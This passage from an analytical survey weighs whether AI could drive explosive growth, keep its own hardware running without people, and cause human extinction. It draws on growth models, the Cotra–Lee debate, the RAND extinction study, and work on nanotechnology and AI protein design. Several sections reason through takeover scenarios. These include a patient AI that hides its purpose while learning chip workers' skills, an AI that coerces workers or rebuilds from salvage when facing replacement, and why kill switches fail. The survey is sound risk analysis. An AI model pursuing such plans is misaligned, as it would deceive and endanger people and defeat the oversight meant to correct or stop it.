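The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make a more general argument about bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They build on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while slow-growing ones become a larger part. Growth may then depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

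Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of production as a chain of tasks with weak links. Every task is necessary, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it does. At zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI could do tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy in unlimited quantities, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

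(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They apply this to cognitive work, which they suppose accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The lower figure counts against the idea that unlimited intelligence would transform the economy by itself, but the calculation leaves out whatever the former office workers do next and any new machines the AI designs.

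Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060. Growth speeds up in both cases because automation and new ideas each lead to more of the other, but it explodes only if the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise writes that faster growth requires "the vast majority of the weak links" to disappear.

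Jones and Tonetti's simulations use estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool of how many tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they themselves call heroic. The results also seem to be sensitive to details. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version of their paper in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

One of Binder's two replies to the argument is that many of the tasks that people may continue to do don't matter for industrial growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and caring for a dementia patient at night, and an economy can multiply its steelworks without doing more of any of these. Their example of rewiring a renovated building is harder to dismiss, since factories need electricians too.

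The other reply is that people who lose their jobs to machines can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the rest. This arithmetic assumes that people do all the tasks at the start, but by Jones and Tonetti's measure they did only about 19% of tasks in 2023. If 5% of all tasks stayed human, that would be about a quarter of the work people do now, and moving everyone to it would allow production to grow about fourfold, which is only two doublings. Retraining would also be difficult if the remaining tasks were skilled.

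Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would direct research at whichever task was slowing them down. The model also lacks digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that without bottlenecks, automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, mostly because AI would speed up the research that improves AI and its chips. They think bottlenecks matter in reality, but that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them.

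Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that the two sides disagree mostly about when, or whether, machines will take over every task. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth becomes explosive if machines do. Once human labour is no longer a weak link, it hardly matters for this argument how much weak links slow growth. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, whereas the fastest scenario that Jones considered in a recent talk has 13% by then. Bayesian Investor relies heavily on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and claims that it will carry over to physical ones. The newest models' mixed results at controlling robots only partly support this claim.

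### Whether governments would stop it

Governments could forbid automated factories, refuse permits for mines or limit the supply of electricity. Binder accepts that regulation will slow growth, but argues that stopping it everywhere would be very hard. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will go to another. If the US gives up the robots and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industry, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

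Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the summary of a podcast interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as the result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The 2017 figures include the cost of following the rules of that time, but they can't include rules that governments might write for an economy without workers. If permits and inspections delayed buildings by an average of two years instead of six months, Binder's rate with emergency running, before accounting for poorer ore and more expensive energy, would fall from about 0.66 to 0.48. Such delays would only slow the explosion, but a ban on new power plants could end it in the country that imposed the ban.

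Countries don't always abandon restraint to keep up with competitors. Germany closed its nuclear plants while neighboring France kept its own running. But an economy that doubles every year would give a country a far greater advantage than cheap electricity does, so the pressure to follow would be much stronger. A better reason to doubt Binder's argument is that a country needs advanced chips, machine tools and capable AI as well as permissive rules. Only a few countries can supply that technology, and they could refuse to sell it.

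### What the calculation takes for granted

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is a maximum. Calculating it can rule out some objections, such as that ore is too scarce or that factories take too long to build, but it can't establish whether anyone will carry out such an expansion. Davidson and colleagues concede the same about their own model, calling it "a statement about possibility".

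The largest assumption in Binder's model is its starting point, where AI and robots can already do all the work of mining, building, manufacturing and repair. He defines AGI loosely as AI that can substitute for human labour across the economy, which requires much more than doing people's cognitive work. He argues that an AI capable of that cognitive work could also operate robots, but the model's growth rates don't test this argument. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics". He grants in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that they may be right.

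Nearly complete automation might be enough to transform the economy, since people could do the remaining tasks while production grew several times over. An AI that means to kill everyone couldn't rely on this, because nobody would be left to do those tasks. If the last 5% of tasks included keeping the power stations or chip factories running, its economy would shrink instead of doubling.

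## Whether AI could keep its own hardware running without people

If everyone died tomorrow, the world's AI systems would stop soon afterwards. Data centres typically keep enough diesel on site to run their generators for a day or two. After that they depend on a grid that people manage and power stations that people supply and repair. The chips would last longer, but nobody would replace the ones that failed.

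Unlike someone making an argument about jobs or political control, anyone who argues that AI will cause human extinction therefore has to explain either how machines would already be able to do all of this work or why the AI would have a goal that doesn't require it to survive. Such a goal isn't absurd, but the AI would still have to keep running until the last isolated survivors were dead, which could take years.

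### What self-sufficiency covers

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer thing to forecast than AGI, a term that people interpret in very different ways. Her test is whether AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots that support them, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. The post, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the work that machines would have to do:

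| Purpose | Work |
|---|---|
| Staying on | Run and repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips |
| Making chips | Mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines |
| Growing | Construct more data centres and power plants |
| Keeping the workforce going | Build, repair and replace the robots that do all of the above |
| Lasting for centuries | Find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry, prepare for solar storms that could damage the grid |

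The number of AIs could grow for a while without any new hardware, because better software would let more copies run on the same chips. But the AIs couldn't put off maintaining the hardware they already had.

The test depends on what machines are already doing when people disappear, as well as on what they could do. Suppose an AI can operate robots well enough to repair power lines, but people still do the repairs because nobody has bought the robots. If those people died, the AI would have to build a repair force while the grid was failing. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies like new technology and want to make AI faster and more cheaply. That is believable for data centres and chip designers, but less so for electric utilities, which are heavily regulated, and for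 mines that sell only a small part of their output to chip makers.

Cotra's test is also stricter than extinction requires. A small AI population that could maintain itself without growing would still outlast us.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. In a 2026 conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

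Lee's doubts about robot bodies account for much of this difference. He thinks the human body may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match, such as fingers that heal after a cut. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but that nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Replacing people might likewise require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

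Cotra replies that the different technology might come first. Superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research and produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her forecast includes this possibility, so anyone who thinks such machines are unlikely should presumably give self-sufficiency within ten years a lower probability than she does.

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Cotra would look for better robot hands, more humanoids, better general-purpose control of robots, and machines doing more of the work of making AI. Lee would look mainly at how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. By these measures, developments in 2026 partly support Cotra, with many more humanoids and better general-purpose control of robots. But few of the humanoids do industrial work, so they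 provide little evidence of how long one would last in a mine.

### What chip workers know

Lee also doubts that the AIs would have all the knowledge they needed. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, and Lee sees similar cases throughout the economy.

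Cotra has two answers. Companies might already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Or the AIs might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

It isn't obvious how profitable it would be to automate chip plants. Lee questions whether a plant would run much faster without its workers. If it wouldn't, the owner would save little more than some salaries. He supposes that machines already do most of the routine work, and that people are there largely because machines sometimes break. Cotra replies that the gain would come from having more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and a shortage of trained staff makes it harder to build plants elsewhere. An AI that had learned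 what the Taiwanese experts know could staff a new plant in Arizona as easily as an old one in Taiwan. Lee agrees that building more plants would be profitable. He suspects that the experts' knowledge is the real bottleneck, which would strengthen the incentive to teach it to an AI but also make it hard to teach.

Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant. A wafer takes around three months to go through all the steps in an advanced plant, so 20 complete attempts, each based on the results of the last, would take about five years. Engineers shorten this by testing steps separately and trying many variations at once, and an AI could do the same. But thinking 100 times faster wouldn't let it speed up the processing of wafers by the same factor.

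An AI might also face an easier problem than the one in Lee's example, where the experts vanish without warning. If it planned to do without people, it could first work beside them for years, recording every adjustment, and then run a plant with the staff at home. It could do this without revealing its purpose, because a chip company would welcome a plant that ran itself. The tacit knowledge of chip workers, though a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, would therefore hinder a patient plan less.

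Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that a chip plant relies on thousands of products from other industries, and that few of their makers have as much reason as chipmakers to train an AI on their work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. She compares this with the history of AI at mental tasks, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at about the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of text. The comparison is reasonable, but those models learned from a huge amount of existing writing, and nobody has a comparable record of how people repair pumps.

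### A person at every mine

Some of the remaining work is hard to automate because of where it takes place. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job and need a person on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile that produces a metal the AI needs.

If every site needs someone on hand at all hours, the number of people required can be much larger than the amount of work suggests. Suppose an AI economy has 200,000 mines, factories, substations and depots, and each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or 840,000 people in total. The total is the same whether they are busy all day or needed only twice a week.

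The AI could reduce the number in ordinary ways. Travelling crews could look after several sites if a breakdown could wait a few days, and larger stocks of spare parts would make waiting easier. The AI could also do without many sites, because an economy with no people in it doesn't need farms, hospitals or clothes. Its best option would be to leave a robot at each site to do the odd jobs under remote control. A rarely used robot wouldn't wear out quickly, which removes part of Lee's worry about durability, but it would have to do the awkward tasks that the other machines couldn't.

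### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. If the number were thirty million, that would be about 1% of the world's workers. She would like somebody to replace her guess with a detailed map of everything that goes into making and running AI, showing what people do and what machines do. Researchers could then track each year how many people could "drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

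The number of people AI needs may well be rising. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, treats skilled labour as a limit on AI's expansion, alongside chips and power. Data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and people who install cooling systems, and Google has announced a $10 million grant to train electricians. Much of this work is construction, which an AI population needs in order to grow. If it stopped growing, it could survive with fewer people than it needs now, at least until the buildings wore out.

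Cotra thinks milestones short of full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy. One would be an AI population that relied on a thousand people to do unskilled work, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces, while millions of robots did everything else. She argues that once an AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, a takeover that relies on willing defectors or coerced workers becomes a much more serious possibility.

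Lee doesn't believe a thousand people would be enough. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through cameras and earpieces if people would put up with it, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people. He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use a thousand bad robots instead and keep repairing them. That is a good argument against expecting an AI to depend on the last thousand people for long. If their work is unskilled and there is that little of it, machines will probably be able to do it soon.

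In a later post, Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones by what would happen to output in an industry if people stopped working in it. Today, output would fall to zero in nearly every industry. A combine harvester makes a farm vastly more productive, but it would sit idle without people.

| Milestone | What happens if people stop working |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls drastically, but machines continue to produce something |
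| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AIs stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were getting in the way |

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip plants, their suppliers and power stations. Adequacy in production may fall slightly short of self-sufficiency. If chips failed faster than the unattended plants could replace them, the AI population would shrink.

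She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy and might reach supremacy within about three years of reaching adequacy. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. She writes that adequacy in production would then "mainly be a matter of" putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control. Lee's objections are almost all about manufacturing the machines, which could take many years even if the AI knew exactly what to do with them.

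### The RAND study and the patient AI

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether AI could kill everyone. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They counted only the death of every person as extinction.

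The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND researchers' findings. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They considered deliberate heating a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though it was unclear to them what AI would contribute. They also warned that several dangers combined could cause extinction even if no single one could.

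All three cases led to the same four requirements, and the team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. An AI could meet three of these (having the objective, controlling key systems and being able to deceive people) without anyone building new machines, because the systems it would control already exist. The fourth, operating without human maintainers, would take an entire industry of new machines. In the pathogen scenario, the team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

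The study helps identify what an AI would need, but its hypothesis is easy to defend because hardly any description of a future event is conclusive. The hypothesis could hold even if extinction were fairly likely. Critics on an online forum also objected that a very capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that three researchers had thought of.

The same critics made a better objection, that an AI could first take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction later by any method and without needing to hurry. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country, because they only have to show enough strength to end resistance. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000.

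The example assumes a good deal, since Germany already had an army in the country, but the objection still weakens the RAND team's argument. An AI in control could have people spend decades building the machines that would replace them, so it would need self-sufficiency only at the end. One forum commenter imagined an AI that kept everybody so happy that they had too few children to replace themselves. Even if each generation were half as large as the last, humanity would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to die out.

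Waiting is risky because the AI has to stay in control throughout. If Lee's median is right and self-sufficiency is 50 years away, an AI that took over today with a 1% risk of losing control each year would have about a 40% chance of losing it before becoming self-sufficient.

### Rebuilding from salvage

Some forum users think an AI might not have to wait, because people would leave so much useful equipment behind. One suggested that a sufficiently clever AI might need only one robot, a roomful of equipment and a roof covered with solar panels. Another agreed that one robot alone wouldn't get much done, but said it would build a crude second robot out of car parts, the two of them would build a third and a fourth, and those four would build up to eight.

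The power supply is manageable. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, day and night. Solar panels in a reasonably sunny place deliver about a sixth of their rated power, averaged over the year, so the server would need batteries and 60 kilowatts of panels, enough to cover the roofs of eight to ten houses. By the estimate in Binder's growth model, one such server could control about 30 robots. But if controlling a robot took 100 times as much computing, each robot would need three or four servers and about 30 roofs of panels.

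The doubling is harder to believe. One person replied that modern manufacturing depends on complicated supply chains and very precise parts, so the robot would wear out long before it could make new chips or solar panels. They also suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less reliable and less dexterous than the one before.

A small loss of quality is enough to stop the process. Suppose the first robot can build three others before it wears out, and each new robot can build only 80% as many as its parent could. The second generation builds 2.4 each, the third 1.9, and the sixth slightly fewer than one. The population peaks at about 26 if it starts from one robot, or about 26,000 if it starts from 1,000, and then declines. Starting with more robots helps only if it lets them set up proper workshops, so that quality stops falling.

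Defenders answer that today's supply chains are complicated because people want cheap goods in large quantities, and that an AI could choose simpler methods. The most advanced chip plants print patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complex machines ever built. An AI could instead draw the patterns with an electron beam, which is far too slow for mass production but probably much easier to set up. This would simplify only one part of the process, because a chip also goes through hundreds of other steps, many of which need extremely pure chemicals.

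If 10% of the existing AI chips failed each year, the stock would take about 44 years to fall to 1% of its original size, so an AI that could manage with 1% of the world's AI chips would have about four decades to learn to make more. Rooftop solar panels last 25 to 30 years and often longer. Robots would be a much tighter limit, since they might wear out in months or a few years, and the world has few that can do varied work. One sceptic guessed that AIs that took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to become able to keep producing robots. Even the low end of that range is much longer than the chips would last.

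Salvage therefore looks like a desperate plan today, but it would become a better one as robots became more common. One forum user noted that a single factory might eventually contain 1,000 robots. Even the person who thought one robot might be enough agreed that basic self-sufficiency would be safer, though waiting for it also carries risks. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might try salvage anyway.

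### Control without independence

Depending on human workers would not prevent an AI from ruling people. Every human ruler has depended on other people for food, weapons and repairs, and many have stayed in power for decades. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. The systems could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

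People already show much of the obedience an AI would need. One forum user pointed out that police officers arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, with no robot involved. Most people with jobs also do what they are told, and they might not know or care whether an instruction came from an AI.

People would have some leverage over an AI that depended on them. Tens of millions of workers could stop it by refusing to maintain its power supply, which they couldn't do if robots did the maintenance. But they would all have to act at roughly the same time, and each would risk losing their wages or worse for a result that depended on everyone else. If AI also ran their hospitals and water pumps, they might cut those off too. A kill switch has the same drawback once an economy relies on AI, because using it could harm people nearly as much as it harmed the AI.

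## Whether design could replace experiment in biology and nanotechnology

An AI that could design tiny machines that copied themselves would need neither human workers nor a robot industry. Bacteria already copy themselves. One bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so after 60 doublings, or 20 hours, its descendants would weigh about a tonne. Real bacteria run out of food long before that, but a machine that lived on air, water and sunlight, and also followed instructions, could outgrow any factory. Davidson and Hadshar expect molecular machines only as the last stage of an industrial explosion, whereas Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start with them.

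### Yudkowsky's mail-order chain

Yudkowsky (2008) described this route in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his scenario, an AI learns to design proteins that fold into the shapes it wants, emails the matching DNA sequences to companies that make DNA to order, and uses payment or deception to get somebody to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a crude machine that can follow instructions, and the AI uses it to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules exactly.

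Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. Some companies at the time advertised delivery within 72 hours, so a week would allow two orders, and nearly everything would have to work on the first attempt. He added that this scenario was only what he could think of himself.

The chain has been influential because it specifies each step from the computer to the physical world, which few early arguments did. Bostrom borrowed its first step. Yudkowsky repeated the chain in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, calling it his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone. In that version, the end product was "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that would multiply using sunlight and common elements from the air. Critics also know the chain well, and at least one has cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether.

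Naming the steps also lets people check them. AlphaFold has largely answered the early doubts about protein folding. Researchers now routinely order custom DNA and proteins, and many people will do small jobs for software. Only the last step, from a beaker of proteins to machines that can build almost anything, is unsupported.

### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for such machines in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in a doctoral thesis five years later. He used cells as his proof of concept. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies, and cells full of ribosomes copy themselves. Programmable molecular machines are therefore physically possible, and Drexler saw no reason to think evolution had found the best ones. He expected engineers to begin with proteins and move on to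 stiffer materials such as diamond. A machine would press reactive molecules together at exactly the right spot, instead of letting them bump into each other at random in a liquid, as chemists do.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought this was impossible. He argued in 2001 that several atoms around the site of a reaction affect it at once, and that there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all, because the fingers are made of atoms too ("fat fingers"). He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off ("sticky fingers").

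Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and neither did ribosomes. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme", a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. The forum post *Grey goo is unlikely* repeats this passage. Smalley argued that enzymes need water, so machines based on them could make wood or bone, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would hold molecules in place mechanically and would need neither enzymes nor water.

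Smalley's objections work well against a robot that picks up single atoms, but by appealing to enzymes he in effect conceded that molecular machines can copy themselves, since every living cell does so using enzymes. His better point was that enzyme-based machines are limited in what they can make. To do without people, an AI would need chips and power cables, which no organism grows.

Drexler's reply also helps Yudkowsky less than it might seem to, because by 2003 Drexler was describing a fixed factory with tiny conveyors, not a swarm of free-living machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which tried to build a working device from his ideas, describes a desktop machine that runs on natural gas, propane or acetylene and needs electricity and cooling. Someone would have to supply these, at least until the machines could build their own supply.

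### How far atom-by-atom building has got

titotal (2023), in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, looked into what happened when people tried to build such a machine. titotal is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, and also consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had done experiments for the Nanofactory Collaboration.

The collaboration began in the early 2000s with a four-step plan: place atoms mechanically on diamond, assemble complicated structures, do this in many places at once, and build a nanofactory. It hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but it didn't finish the first step.

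Almost all of its published work was theoretical. In one paper that titotal explains, the researchers simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale a tool can't simply release the atoms. titotal compares the job to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then ripping your hand away. The calculations showed that it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface. In four out of five simulations with germanium in the tip, the tool failed to leave the atoms behind. A later paper reported success every time, which titotal found hard to believe, although a commenter suggested a physical reason why it might be right. Two of the tools could also fuse if they touched, which would be a problem in a factory that used many of them.

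The experimenters had no practical way to see whether they had put an atom in the right place, because only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface. None of these calculations addressed that problem. Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months and switched to silicon, where it used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found hardly any work on the diamond project after 2013.

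Other kinds of molecular engineering have gone better. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's initials with xenon atoms. Chemists have built a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up a molecule, move it and put it down. They have also built "nanocars" that roll at up to 300 nanometres an hour, a speed at which crossing a finger would take about eight years. titotal considers machines made of DNA the most promising, and one team has used such a machine against tumours in mice. But titotal doubts that biological machines would help much in building Drexler's kind, because a floppy protein arm wouldn't stop two tools from sticking together.

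titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology, if it ever works, will take at least 60 years at the current rate of research. One commenter objected that titotal's estimates leave out an intelligence explosion, so they have little bearing on a superintelligence. That is a fair objection to the date, but a superintelligence trying to build on diamond would still need to see its results, and someone would have to make any better microscope it designed.

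Another commenter replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need diamond machines, because engineered microbes would do. This started an argument about how much a failed mechanism should count against the general claim. Suppose Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert tells her the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. One participant wrote that she may be right, but her listeners should now be a little less confident that the ship will sink. Others answered that the diamond machines had only ever been an example. Lowering one's confidence seems more justified, because Yudkowsky presumably chose an especially clear example, though the change may be small for someone whose worry never depended on it.

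The same discussion mentions two or perhaps three private companies that were still trying to build things atom by atom. Progress since 2023 has been more visible in biology, where AI now designs proteins that laboratories can make and test within weeks.

### Whether thinking can replace trial and error

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that greater intelligence is enough to solve problems "thinkism." In a 2008 essay, he used curing cancer and extending life as examples. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Finding it requires experiments, and experiments on living things can't go faster than the biological processes they study. Simulations can save time, but someone has to check them against the real thing.

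AlphaFold is the best counterexample. Finding one protein's structure by experiment could take months or years, and AlphaFold predicts most of them in minutes. But it learned from about 170,000 structures already found by experiment. It shows that an AI can get far more out of old experiments than people had, which Kelly underrated. This still requires that the experiments have been done, and no comparable set of records exists for tools that place carbon on diamond.

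*Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post whose title uses Yudkowsky's initials, applies Kelly's kind of argument to the mail-order chain. According to the post, the chain's unstated assumption is that an AI could carry out the plan without much trial and error. People have sometimes built things very quickly, such as an American jet fighter in 143 days, but they were improving on decades of earlier work. New kinds of technology took much longer:

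| Technology | Start and end points in the post | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | First work by the Wright brothers to mass production | 27 |
| mRNA vaccines | First synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine | 36 |
| Atomic bombs | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| Submarines | First working example to the first sinking of a warship | 63 |

The post concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years because it would depend on people to carry out its experiments, but it doesn't present this as very reassuring. It predicts that AGI will arrive in about 2040, that people will spend decades letting it take over supply chains and run experiments for their own benefit, and that it will then kill them.

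The dates are weak evidence for 30 years. One reply pointed out that hardly anyone was working on submarines for much of those 63 years, and that many inventions had to wait for better materials. An AI would also start with modern physics and chemistry. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need lots of trial and error, but thought it could do this much faster than people can if people cooperated with it. Having to work in secret might slow it down a great deal.

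A more technical reply was that an AI could avoid the hardest predictions by building a machine from many simple proteins whose behaviour it understood, instead of a few complicated ones. Engineers routinely build things from simple, well-understood parts, though the parts still have to work together.

One commenter doubted that people would survive a year after the release of an AGI that could plan as well as most accountants. The commenter promised a detailed explanation of how the AGI would manage the physical work, and said the draft was about 45% finished. Someone later asked what had happened to the draft, because the commenter's account appeared to be gone.

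titotal points out that simulating anything but tiny systems with exact quantum calculations is far too hard, so physicists use approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A commenter replied that a patient AI could easily wait for weeks. A bigger difficulty is that it usually takes an experiment to find out when an approximation has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes computer-only tests of protein models as "often of limited value", because models that score better may not be more useful in the real world.

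A simple formula shows which improvements would matter most. Suppose a project takes *R* rounds of design and testing. In each round, people would spend a time *h* on thinking, an AI thinks *k* times faster, and making and testing the designs takes a time *e*. The total is

*T* = *R*(*h*/*k* + *e*)

If a project takes 20 rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of laboratory work, people need 80 weeks. An AI that thinks 100 times faster still needs about 40, nearly all of it laboratory time, so even infinitely fast thinking would barely help further. If the AI also designs so well that it needs only five rounds, the total falls to about 10 weeks. Better judgement about what to try next, or a faster laboratory, would therefore save more time than further increases in thinking speed.

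Amodei took a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked what limits the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an AI achieves by being smarter, and listed five things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines take time to run.
- **Lack of data.** Without the right measurements, more intelligence may not help.
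- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, clinical trials and unwilling patients all take time.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Amodei thinks intelligence can work around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better instruments or experiments that need fewer animals. He also observes that slow experiments did not cause some of the delays in biology. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

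Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The same tenfold speed-up would cut the 30 years in *Contra EY* to three, still about 150 times as long as Yudkowsky's week. Amodei's estimate is a guess, and he assumes that AI openly directs laboratories full of people and equipment. An AI that had to hide its purpose would get less help.

### Proteins designed by AI

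The best recent evidence comes from designing small proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is often a first step towards a medicine. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which two Claude models designed such proteins for 16 targets. People chose the targets, wrote a 16,000-word guide to the work and provided a computing budget. The models then worked with publicly available protein-design software for 24 to 48 hours, without human input into any design decision, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

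Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins exactly as Claude specified and measured whether they bound. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound. On a target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. But success varied a lot between targets, and Adaptyv Bio reports that none of the designs for a protein called MBP bound.

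OpenAI's result from November 2026 relied less on specialized software for the design itself. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports binding for all five targets tested. Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, 18 of them to a single target. GPT-6.2 proposed the proteins' shapes using reasoning and ordinary code. A specialized model then chose the amino acids, two others filtered the candidates, and the company Onava made and tested the proteins.

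凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. The two projects shared only three of the five targets, so the comparison is rough. The report also says that OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion, by 43.7% to 27.8%, at designing proteins around a required structural feature. This was a computer test, a kind OpenAI had said was often of limited value.

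Both companies' binders went through a single round of laboratory testing, and the AI had no chance to revise them. By that measure, thinking has replaced much of the experimental work. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects of this kind tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find some that bound, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds.

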